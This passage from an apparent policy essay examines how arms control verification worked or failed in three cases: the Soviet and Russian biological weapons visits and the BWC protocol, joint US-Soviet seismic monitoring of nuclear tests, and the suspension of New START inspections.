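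In May 1993 negotiators agreed on rules to protect commercial secrets. The rules introduced managed access and significantly limited what visitors could do. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors still found large production halls in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols, and space for weapons-filling lines. Some rooms had far stricter containment than the work in them required. These findings suggested weapons work after 1975, when the treaty was already in force, but Kelly concedes that the visits produced no "smoking gun". The visits also could not show whether the programme had stopped.

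The quota of four visits caused trouble immediately. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. The Russians treated each legal entity as a separate site and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up a visit somewhere else. Four visits could also cover only a small part of a programme with about 50 suspect sites. Kelly thought that equal numbers of visits would have become unworkable had the visits continued, because Russia had so many sites of concern.

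### Pfizer and the military laboratories

The Russians made half of their return visits to plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The plant at Vigo, Indiana, had been a government factory in the Second World War, equipped to grow anthrax and fill weapons. What remained of that equipment clearly dated from the 1940s. The other plant, at Groton, Connecticut, was a working commercial site. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company's business, but they sent "shock waves" through the American drug industry.

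The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went better. The Russians suspected that the firm made anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. British officials helped the company prepare, and it satisfied the Russian requests without much difficulty. Preparation probably explains part of the difference, though Evans Medical's work was also simpler to explain than Pfizer's.

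Within weeks Radio Moscow reported that Pfizer was producing biological weapons and modernising equipment designed to make them. Leitenberg calls this disinformation and notes that the charges matched what Western inspectors had reported about Russian laboratories. By 1995 Russian diplomats were citing the charges as the reason for keeping the West out of military sites. Some Russian officials may have believed them, because Moscow had long doubted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, and a visit to a modern drug factory was unlikely to disprove them.

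Talks on access continued in 1994 but were slowed by procedure. New rules limited each visit to two days and kept visitors from seeing an entire site. The United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes in April. Russia gave none until October, and its account fell well short of what they had expected. David Franz, an American army scientist, attended the October talks in Moscow. In a recollection published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), Franz describes diplomats haggling over how many laboratories one side could see in return for showing one of its own. They sent Franz and a Russian colonel, also a scientist, to another room to settle a passage that was "only science". The two finished in about twenty minutes and returned to find the others still arguing about the shape of the table.

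In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open its military sites that August. A year later nobody had visited them, and the parties had also begun to argue about sites in other countries and weapons sites that had been active before 1975. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who never replied, and the process ended.

According to Kelly, the demand for reciprocity was the first thing to erode Western confidence. The West in effect wanted a challenge inspection, which is one-sided because it responds to a suspicion about one party. Return visits drew attention away from Russia and gave it an opportunity to make counter-accusations. But Kelly admits that reciprocity kept the process going and would have been hard to avoid. It probably helped Soviet officials win over laboratory directors who were being told to let foreigners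 into secret buildings.

The condition looks more like an excuse than the cause of the failure. Soviet officials were hiding rooms in January 1991, eleven months before their own team went to the United States. That team saw Fort Detrick and Dugway, both military sites, so Moscow kept refusing a kind of access it had already received. The visits still had some effect. Kelly credits the process with confirming Pasechnik's information and encouraging Yeltsin's admission, and some equipment at Obolensk was gone by 1994, though Russia's economic collapse may have contributed more to conversion than the visits did.

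### Why equal visits gave unequal information

Dual-use research uses equipment and methods that serve both lawful and forbidden work. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, described peaceful and military research on disease as "virtually indistinguishable". For example, measuring how a germ behaves in an aerosol may help a doctor protect hospital patients or help an army infect a city.

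Suppose visitors think a laboratory is equally likely to be working on weapons or doing lawful defence research. Suppose also that 90% of weapons laboratories and 60% of lawful ones have an aerosol chamber. Finding a chamber then raises the probability of weapons work from 50% to only 60%, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6). Finding something present in 90% of weapons laboratories but 1% of lawful ones would raise it to about 99%. At a chemical site, traces of nerve agent are almost that strong as evidence. Biological laboratories offer few signs as clear, because a defence laboratory may lawfully keep small amounts of the germs it studies.

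Outside information can make up for this. Thanks to Pasechnik, and later a second defector, the Western teams knew which rooms to ask for and could tell when an explanation was false. A visitor without that knowledge might have believed that the mill in Leningrad was for salt. The Russians had no comparable source on Groton, where there was nothing forbidden for a defector to describe. They could learn how a leading company arranged its production, but they could not confirm that it was innocent. Exchanging visits one for one therefore gave the West evidence about weapons and gave Russia, at best, commercial information and material for an accusation.

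Concealment makes the problem worse because a company that covers its equipment to protect a secret looks much like a weapons laboratory doing the same. Kelly found that managed access worked only when the host cooperated closely, and that abusing it created new suspicion.

### The draft inspection protocol

While the trilateral visits were failing, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were trying to write inspection rules that would apply to all of them. A 1994 mandate called for measures that covered all relevant facilities but were "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Negotiations began in 1995. In 1998 Clinton and Yeltsin jointly urged the negotiators to finish (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention*, 1998).

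The draft protocol had three main parts. Governments would declare certain laboratories and plants each year. Inspectors would visit some declared sites without alleging a violation, either at random (transparency visits) or to clear up a doubtful declaration (clarification visits). A state that suspected a serious violation could ask for a challenge investigation.

Drug and biotechnology companies accepted declarations and challenge investigations, according to the trade reporter Seachrist, but opposed the visits in between. Investigations were more intrusive than visits, but they would have been rare, and the accusing state would have had to present its case first. Three trade associations called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger company research. In *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, Woollett (1998) based the industry's case on the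 loss of trade secrets, unfair damage to a company's reputation and the cost of new regulation. The concern about reputation was plausible after Radio Moscow's broadcasts about Pfizer.

The United States also held a trial visit at a government-owned facility. *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (Brown, 2021) summarises the results for the Commerce Department. The visiting team picked up only limited proprietary information, so the protections partly worked. But the host found it "almost impossible" to show that no weapons work was taking place, and the team grew more suspicious of the areas it could not enter, even though the host offered alternatives. The findings come from one trial at one site, and the department reporting them opposed the protocol, but they agree closely with what Kelly had seen in Russia.

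### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. His speech, published as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), mostly explained why the Chemical Weapons Convention was the wrong model. The main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so a treaty can list all the plants and have them inspected. Relevant biological facilities, by contrast, numbered in the thousands or tens of thousands in the United States alone, and they kept changing. The draft would therefore have covered an almost random selection of sites and sent inspectors to a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

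Measuring quantities is of little help to biological inspectors either. Chemical inspectors can compare the tonnes a plant produces with the tonnes it ships. Brown points out that a single bacterium weighs about a picogram, a trillionth of a gram, and can divide every 15 minutes. At that rate, and with enough nutrients, one cell would become about a gram of bacteria in ten hours. Someone could replace a small missing sample overnight, or grow a large stock when they wanted it.

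Mahley also objected that visits would expose trade secrets and American work on defence against germ weapons. This is consistent with his objection that inspectors would learn nothing useful, because the layout of a production line in a dual-use laboratory may show a competitor how to make a drug more cheaply without showing anyone whether the line has ever made a weapon. This is an extreme form of the transparency-security trade-off. Biology has both of the features that Vaynman and Volpe associate with failed agreements, since its peaceful and military uses are hard to tell apart and its equipment is widespread.

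The negotiators also disagreed about export controls on biological equipment. Some governments wanted these controls abolished once the protocol came into force, in return for accepting inspections. Mahley refused, arguing that the convention was a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty.

The best reply to Mahley was that visits could be useful even if they caught no one. An article from the Arms Control Association cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director, who reasoned that a cheating state would ideally hide its programme in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment openly. If the plant were open to visits, the state would have to move the work to a secret site, which would be incriminating if discovered. Biopreparat partly supports this argument, since it relied on that kind of cover. But its managers also showed visitors around and explained away what they saw, so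 a determined state might have risked the visits.

Pearson, Dando and Sims, three British supporters of the protocol, answered within weeks that the American reasoning was illogical and that several of the concerns had no basis in the draft. Others thought the draft, which already included a number of American demands, was too weak. A critic writing for the Arms Control Association objected that it exempted many defence laboratories. A country with fewer than ten qualifying laboratories had to declare only the largest 80%, so a government with five could have left one undeclared.

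The United States probably did not cause the protocol to fail on its own. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) argues that the talks were heading for deadlock anyway, because some states had always wanted to weaken the convention. The historian Jez Littlewood, in a book reviewed in Tucker's *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, found the draft less complete than its supporters claimed, and neither as strong as they said nor as weak as its opponents said. But the United States did more than reject the text. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen 2002) describes how, less than two hours before a conference was due to close that December, American delegates proposed ending the negotiating mandate itself. The conference adjourned for a year.

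### Verification talks up to 2026

Members of the convention have returned to the subject several times without agreeing on any inspections. The Trench's *Days of Future Past* reports that in 2014 Russia proposed new talks on a binding protocol and an international body to run it. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme and took the complaint to the UN Security Council, without success. That year the United States backed an expert working group to re-examine verification and compliance, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

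Dando and Whitby, writing in January 2025, thought rapid progress unlikely. In the meantime governments rely on voluntary annual reports about their laboratories, and even these are now disputed. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* complains that five of NATO's 32 members filed no report in 2026 and that only 19 of the 27 reports filed are public. In November 2026 Khotcholava was still discussing what new measures should cover, in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the working group in Geneva that the convention has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

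## Monitoring nuclear tests: scientists first, governments later

In the summer of 1986, American scientists set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Soviet scientists were supposed to get matching stations around the American test site in Nevada, but they could not work there for almost two years. In August and September 1988, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site, and in 1990 the two ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974. Access was unequal at first and strictly equal later. The hosts risked less than the biological laboratories did, because a seismometer records little besides ground motion.

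### The agreement of May 1986

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had never done seismic research. In Moscow on 22 May 1986, its staff scientist Thomas Cochran proposed the stations, and six days later the group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, recounts that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an export licence in just over a week. It recruited seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California and from universities in Nevada and Colorado. Soviet and American researchers had long visited one another under academy exchanges with fixed quotas, but never to monitor a weapons test site.

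Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in mid-1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that nobody could reliably verify a ban and that the American arsenal still needed testing. NRDC's political aim was to remove the first objection.

The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and two more opened at Bayanaul and Karasu by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the test site. The team began with portable instruments while Soviet workers built permanent stations, which *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes in detail. The main sensors sat in granite boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less background noise.

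Even the portable equipment recorded clear vibrations of up to 30 cycles a second from an event 626 kilometres away. High frequencies matter because a state could try to muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens slow vibrations much more than fast ones. Cochran cites an estimate that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could monitor a ban on tests above one kiloton even if the Soviets tried to muffle their tests this way.

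The Soviet hosts controlled what the stations could record. After the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, an official flew to each station a few days before every test to make sure the instruments were shut down and sealed. Getting the Americans back to restart them was hard, so the stations were off about half the time in the first weeks. Cochran thought this tolerable because the project was meant to show that such stations could detect secret tests, and the shutdowns gave NRDC advance notice of the official tests.

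### Obstacles to the return visits

In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose station sites around the Nevada test site. The administration delayed their visas, then said the seismologists could see the proposed sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring an explosion with a cable buried beside it. "We are seismologists, not nuclear specialists," the team's leader, Igor Nersesov, told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*. The visitors declined, got seven days in the country, and picked the sites in California from slides, rock samples and maps.

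This reciprocity condition exchanged unlike things, offering field access in return for attendance at a demonstration. President Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX that April, and they had not come. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) complained that the administration was using the visas to push its own main proposal on nuclear testing. Cochran went further and called it propaganda. He was hardly neutral, but the facts mostly support him. The seismologists knew nothing about CORRTEX, and the administration kept the restriction even after the Soviet Academy offered to send people who did. NRDC also reported quiet help from within the executive branch, however, so the administration was not uniformly hostile.

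Soviet openness had limits too. The same newspaper article reported that the Americans had unhindered access to the Soviet test site. *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history based on archives and interviews, says instead that the site was closed to them. They received maps, geological data and a free choice of locations nearby.

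| | Kazakhstan | Nevada and California |
|---|---|---|
| First instruments | July 1986 | February 1987 |
| Visiting scientists at work in the field | July 1986 | April 1988 |
| Permanent network running | 1987 | Early 1988 |
| Joint chemical explosions | September 1987 | April 1988 |

The State Department dropped the restriction in the spring of 1988. An NRDC lawyer then told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets at last had the freedom Americans had enjoyed for almost two years (*U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*). Soviet engineers installed their own digital recording system next to American equipment at Deep Springs, California. They had needed time to build it because American instruments were more advanced, as their institute had conceded in 1986. If the Soviet Academy had insisted on like-for-like access from the start, the dispute over visas would probably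 have closed the Kazakh stations within months.

### Why Soviet tests looked too large

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had still not ratified it in March 1987, when the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Seismic data provided the most reliable evidence of whether the tests had exceeded the limit.

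Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps, which the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, set out in 1988. They first calculate a magnitude from the P wave, the compression wave that arrives first:

m_b = log(A/T) + B.

Here A is the largest amplitude in nanometres during the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Seismologists then convert the magnitude into a yield using a line fitted to earlier explosions of known size.

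The United States knew the yields of its own tests and some French ones, but very few Soviet yields. The unusually hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's strength, while the cooler rock under Semipalatinsk lets more through. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, so P waves from a Soviet test were about twice as strong as those from a similar American one.

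The formulas in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) show how much this matters. With W as the yield in kilotons, they are:

Nevada: m_b = 0.86 log W + 3.87

East Kazakhstan: m_b = 0.77 log W + 4.45

A Soviet test of 100 kilotons, well within the limit, has a magnitude of 0.77 × 2 + 4.45 = 5.99. An analyst who wrongly used the Nevada formula would get log W = (5.99 − 3.87)/0.86 = 2.47, or about 290 kilotons. The same mistake would make any Soviet test above roughly 48 kilotons seem to break the treaty.

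American analysts did not leave the error wholly uncorrected. They subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes, and the quarrel was over its size. For the same 100-kiloton test, the Nevada formula gives these results:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 292 |
| 0.1 | 223 |
| 0.2 | 171 |
| 0.3 | 131 |
| 0.4 | 100 |

A difference of one-tenth of a unit could therefore turn a legal test into an apparent violation. The formulas apply to yields below 150 kilotons, so estimates above that are rough. Seismologists derived the formulas after the two countries had begun to share data. In the 1980s the right correction was a matter of judgement. Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the government raised it several times.

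With a correction of 0.35, the six largest Soviet tests at the site between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment added that a lower correction put about ten Soviet tests over the limit, but that the same method put about as many American tests over it. Random error produces such results when both countries test close to a limit. Evernden and Marsh also concluded in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that the accusations of cheating were wrong. Soviet readers could not follow the argument because censors cut articles about it out of Western journals, including articles that cleared the Soviet Union.

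The Kazakh stations could help determine the correction even though they were switched off during Soviet tests. A P wave loses the same share of its strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the opposite direction. Scientists could therefore measure that loss directly by recording American tests, whose yields the US government knew. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, the project found that Soviet explosions should produce waves more than twice as large as American explosions of the same yield at the same distance. Three stations at 200 to 300 kilometres could also detect explosions as small as 0.01 kilotons.

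Most of this was not new to specialists. Participants told the historians Amramina and Pilipenko that they had already known about the difference in geology and trusted seismic methods. In the historians' view, the project's main achievement was to demonstrate these things publicly, which made them harder for politicians to deny.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

To calibrate the Soviet site fully, seismologists needed an explosion there whose yield they knew from another method. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that without calibration, seismic measurements of large Soviet tests were accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, so an estimate of 150 kilotons would mean a true yield between 100 and 225 kilotons, with 95% confidence. Calibration would reduce the factor to 1.3 and the range to about 115 to 195 kilotons. The claimed accuracy of CORRTEX was also a factor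 of 1.3.

CORRTEX required much closer access. Morrison (1987) explains in *Test ban compliance* that technicians lowered a cable into a hole about 50 feet from the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed and short-circuited the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield. Soviet experts objected that the method depended on accurate information about the rock and the cable's position, which a host could falsify to cheat. If monitors did not know these details well, the error could reach a factor of two or more. The method also worked poorly below 75 kilotons. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that neither government had been comfortable with foreign inspectors so close to a bomb.

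Experts from the two countries had first compared methods in Geneva in July 1986, the month the first Kazakh station opened. Formal talks began in late 1987, and that December the two governments agreed to try out the methods together. In January 1988, after an American team visited the Soviet test site, 20 Soviet scientists travelled to the Nevada site, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Scientists Check Out Vegas and A-Test Site*. The governments signed the detailed agreement at the Moscow summit in May.

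The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one nuclear explosion in each country. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Reagan presented it in a statement as a step towards agreed verification measures for the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At both, American and Soviet teams measured the yield side by side, using the shock wave in the nearby rock.

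Seismologists recorded the Soviet explosion as well. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) estimated its yield at 118 kilotons using four stations within 750 kilometres. They relied on Lg waves, which travel through the crust and largely avoid the hot rock that distorts P waves. Amramina and Pilipenko report that both Soviet and American specialists used the experiment's results to determine that no test at Semipalatinsk had broken the 150-kiloton limit.

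Reagan drew a different lesson, saying on the day of the second test that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The Office of Technology Assessment had argued that spring that monitors could use CORRTEX to calibrate a site and then rely on seismology instead. The protocol that the two countries signed in June 1990 provided for both approaches. It let inspectors visit explosion sites and gave each side the use of three seismic stations in the testing country's network. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed.

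The experiment almost certainly helped, because it replaced an argument about how to interpret distant signals with measurements that both sides had made. Neither side could easily call the exchange unfair, since each government opened one test to the other, using similar methods, and the two tests took place within a month of each other.

### Did the scientists make the official exchange possible?

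Amramina and Pilipenko believe that the private project broke the deadlock by removing the main argument against a test ban. NRDC credited the project with leading the House of Representatives to vote on 8 August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. But Congress dropped the measure that autumn, and no comprehensive ban followed for a decade.

Gorbachev's rise to power explains much of the rest. Before Cochran made the proposal, Gorbachev had already stopped testing and promised that verification would be no obstacle. The project was also private only on the American side. The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the agreement in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), a resolution dated the day the first station opened, and told its propaganda department to publicise it. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry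 responsible for monitoring equipment both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests, so the scientists could hardly have gone ahead without the leadership's protection. The same leadership had offered sweeping inspections in the missile talks.

The order of events in Nevada is also a reason not to give the scientists too much credit. Official Soviet visitors toured the test site three months before the seismologists were free to work at their own stations, so the governments' exchange may have made the private one possible. The Joint Verification Experiment used the kind of measurement that the administration had been promoting since 1986, not the one NRDC favoured. *Lab-to-Lab*, a history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, traces the experiment to weapons-laboratory specialists whom the two governments sent to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats.

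Both exchanges therefore seem to have required a new leader in Moscow, and the official one might well have happened without NRDC. The scientists probably made it easier. They showed that Americans could work near a Soviet test site for months without an incident, and the seismic stations in the 1990 protocol resemble the scientists' network more than they resemble CORRTEX.

The argument for starting with non-governmental scientists is that they can accept terms that governments might not. NRDC accepted sealed instruments and unequal access, which the US Senate would have been very unlikely to approve in a treaty, and its doing so set no precedent for either government. Researchers running a joint trial of AI verification tools might have the same freedom, but they too would need a government willing to grant access first.

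## New START: inspections suspended in answer to one another

In 1988 each government observed one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. New START gave the two countries regular, equal access to each other's long-range nuclear forces. From 2011 each side could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and both sides carried out inspections until the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to admit American inspectors, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. By June 2023 each government was withholding most of the information it was required to give the other. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

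### How the treaty checked each side's forces

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Up to ten of the 18 yearly inspections were Type One, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The other eight were Type Two, at sites that held only non-deployed equipment, such as storage depots. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the Type One inspection of a missile base, which was a spot check. The host declared how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads by eye. The host could cover the warheads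 to hide their design.

Opening every missile would have severely disrupted a base. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), a brief by American, Russian and German experts, the two sides thought that checking one missile created enough risk of discovery to deter cheating. That risk depended on how much a state cheated. If a country put an extra warhead on 10% of its missiles and inspectors picked ten missiles at random over a year, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the country overloaded only 1%, the chance would be just under 10%.

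The inspectors could also check what they saw against data supplied by the other side. Twice a year each side sent the other a database of its forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between these exchanges, the two sides sent a combined total of about 2,000 notifications a year about changes, such as a missile going into storage. They also exchanged telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test, for an equal number of launches, up to five a year. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, met at least twice a year to settle disputes.

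The two countries had carried out 328 inspections when inspections stopped in March 2020. The full rate of 36 a year would come to 324 over nine years, so hardly any had gone unused. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2023) gives the total of 328, along with a count of 25,449 notifications up to February 2023.

### From a shared pause to a Russian refusal

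The two governments agreed to halt inspections because of the pandemic, but they kept exchanging data and notifications. From mid-2021 they discussed restarting inspections but could not agree, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia then invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western countries closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. In June the United States ended its part in the pause. On 8 August it told Russia it intended to carry out an inspection, and Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection.

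The treaty's protocol allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) argued that normal flights to the United States had stopped, that American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules for inspectors and aircrew. The ministry said American teams had none of these problems, which gave the United States "unilateral advantages" and broke the principles of "parity and equality". It also cited the number of Covid cases in the United States, and promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems.

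American officials replied that Russian inspectors had the necessary visas and usable routes for their aircraft, and could take commercial flights instead (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). They also said that Russia had misused the exemption clause, which was meant for particular conditions at particular sites.

The commission was due to discuss the problem in Egypt in November 2022. Russia called the meeting off four days before, blaming the state of relations with Washington, and then refused to reschedule it. On 31 January 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating its duties to admit inspectors and to attend the commission. Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending the treaty but not withdrawing from it. A week later, Russia gave formal notice and stopped sending notifications, though it promised to respect the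 numerical limits.

The United States responded in two stages, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On 30 March, it withheld its database after confirming that Russia would not send its own. On 1 June, it stopped sending notifications and telemetry, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft. Russia had complained ten months earlier that it could not get its inspectors to the United States, but the United States did not refuse to let them in until it took these June measures.

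| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting inspectors | Refused from August 2022 | Refused from June 2023 |
| Meeting in the commission | Refused from November 2022 | Remained willing |
| Sending the twice-yearly database | Stopped in March 2023 | Stopped in March 2023 |
| Reporting changes to forces | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Announcing missile launches | Continued under a 1988 agreement | Continued under the same agreement |
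| Respecting the numerical limits | Promised until February 2026 | Promised the same |

### Suspension and countermeasures in law

Russia said it was suspending the treaty, while the United States said it was taking countermeasures. Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A lawful suspension releases both parties from the suspended duties. However, *Implications of the New START Suspension*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, points out that Article 72 forbids them from obstructing the treaty's resumption.

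A countermeasure leaves those duties in force but excuses the state taking it for not performing them. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions: the countermeasure must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the other state complies.

This gave the Biden administration a good reason to avoid Article 60. Suspending the treaty itself would have released Russia from the inspections the United States was demanding. With countermeasures, the United States could still insist that Russia owed those inspections, but it had to be ready to resume its own duties if Russia complied. Withholding telemetry hardly needed this legal defence, because the treaty required an exchange only after the commission had agreed on the number of launches, and Russia would not meet.

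One of Russia's two legal arguments was that the United States had materially breached the treaty. Russia said it could not confirm that 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers had lost their nuclear role. The charge was serious because the United States was already declaring 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the treaty limit, and counting the disputed 97 would have put it well over. American officials answered that they had shown the converted equipment to Russian inspectors and had worked out further procedures for the launch tubes. Russia had raised the matter for years without suspending anything, and it was now boycotting the commission that could have settled it.

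Russia also argued that American policy on Ukraine was a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground for suspension under Article 62. Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, cites a reply by Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated the treaty for the United States. They argued that aid to Ukraine changed neither the basis of the treaty nor the extent of either side's duties under it. That seems right, since a war in a third country doesn't make missiles harder to count.

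But neither government could make the other accept its view of the law. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) describes a precedent. Russia suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and the United States refused to recognise the suspension, but this made no material difference to what Russia did. A countermeasure has the same weakness, because the state that takes it also decides whether the other side broke the rules first.

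### Was unequal access the real reason?

Russia's complaint had some basis. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian planes, and Russia had imposed no matching obstacle on American inspectors. American visas would not fully resolve the complaint, because Russia also objected to the visa rules of transit countries.

Even so, Russia did little to find out whether its inspectors could travel. According to the State Department, Russia had last announced an inspection team on 25 February 2020. If it had announced one in the summer of 2022 and a transit country had refused the plane, it would have had strong evidence for its case. The Russian ministry said only that it had asked the countries concerned about their airspace and received no answer.

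Russia's reasons also kept changing. In August 2022 it cited flights, visas and Covid. By November it cited the general state of relations, and in February 2023 it objected that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on it in Ukraine. Its Foreign Ministry said the suspension could be reversed if the United States made efforts towards "general de-escalation", a condition unrelated to airspace. The ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) gives American missile defences as a key grievance and doesn't mention flights or visas.

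Russia also objected on security grounds. Ukraine had attacked air bases that housed Russian nuclear bombers, and Russian officials called it cynical to ask for inspections of the same bases. This is a weak example of the transparency-security trade-off. Russia had accepted such visits for nine years, and Steve Fetter, an American arms control expert, said in an interview reposted by the Energy Communities Alliance that the locations of the bases were well known and that inspectors would learn nothing useful for an attack.

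Travel was probably a real difficulty in 2022, but one that Russia had no wish to solve. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Did Putin just inch Russia and the U.S. closer to nuclear war?* (2023), suggested that the suspension gave legal cover to the earlier refusals. Parsie thinks Russia wanted leverage over American policy in Ukraine. Both could be true, and either way the demand for equal access helped Russia by letting it present a refusal as a defence of the treaty.

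### What satellites could still show

Each side still had its national technical means, the treaty's term for satellites and other intelligence equipment that a country operates itself. A Hoover Institution article notes that these had always been the main American monitoring tool. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large and take years to build, so the Deep Cuts paper predicted that each country could check the limit of 800 launchers and bombers with high confidence. It predicted slightly less confidence for the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

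Warheads were much harder to count because they sit under a missile's nose cone. Both countries had met the treaty's limits partly by loading missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, and both had spare warheads in storage. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

American findings on the warhead limit became less certain, though not steadily.

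| Year | American finding on Russia's 1,550-warhead limit |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Unable to confirm compliance for the whole year; probably under the limit at the end |
| 2023 | Probably did not exceed it |
| 2024 | Unable to confirm compliance; may have exceeded it by a small number at times |

The finding for 2023 is odd because American officials expressed more confidence after losing the Russian data than before. Parsie reports that one critic, Matthew Costlow, thought the finding was hard to believe. In the report covering 2024, the State Department was still highly confident that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits. It also conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads, which is consistent with inspectors checking only a sample.

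The remaining doubt was politically awkward for the treaty's supporters. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2023), an American think tank critical of their position, recalled that the Obama administration had called the loss of inspections dangerous when it sought Senate approval for the treaty in 2010. NIPP found it curious that some supporters now saw little cause for alarm. Inspections mattered less for detecting a large build-up than some claims in 2010 had implied, but without them neither side could show that it was staying within a limit it had nearly reached.

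### Did withholding data gain anything?

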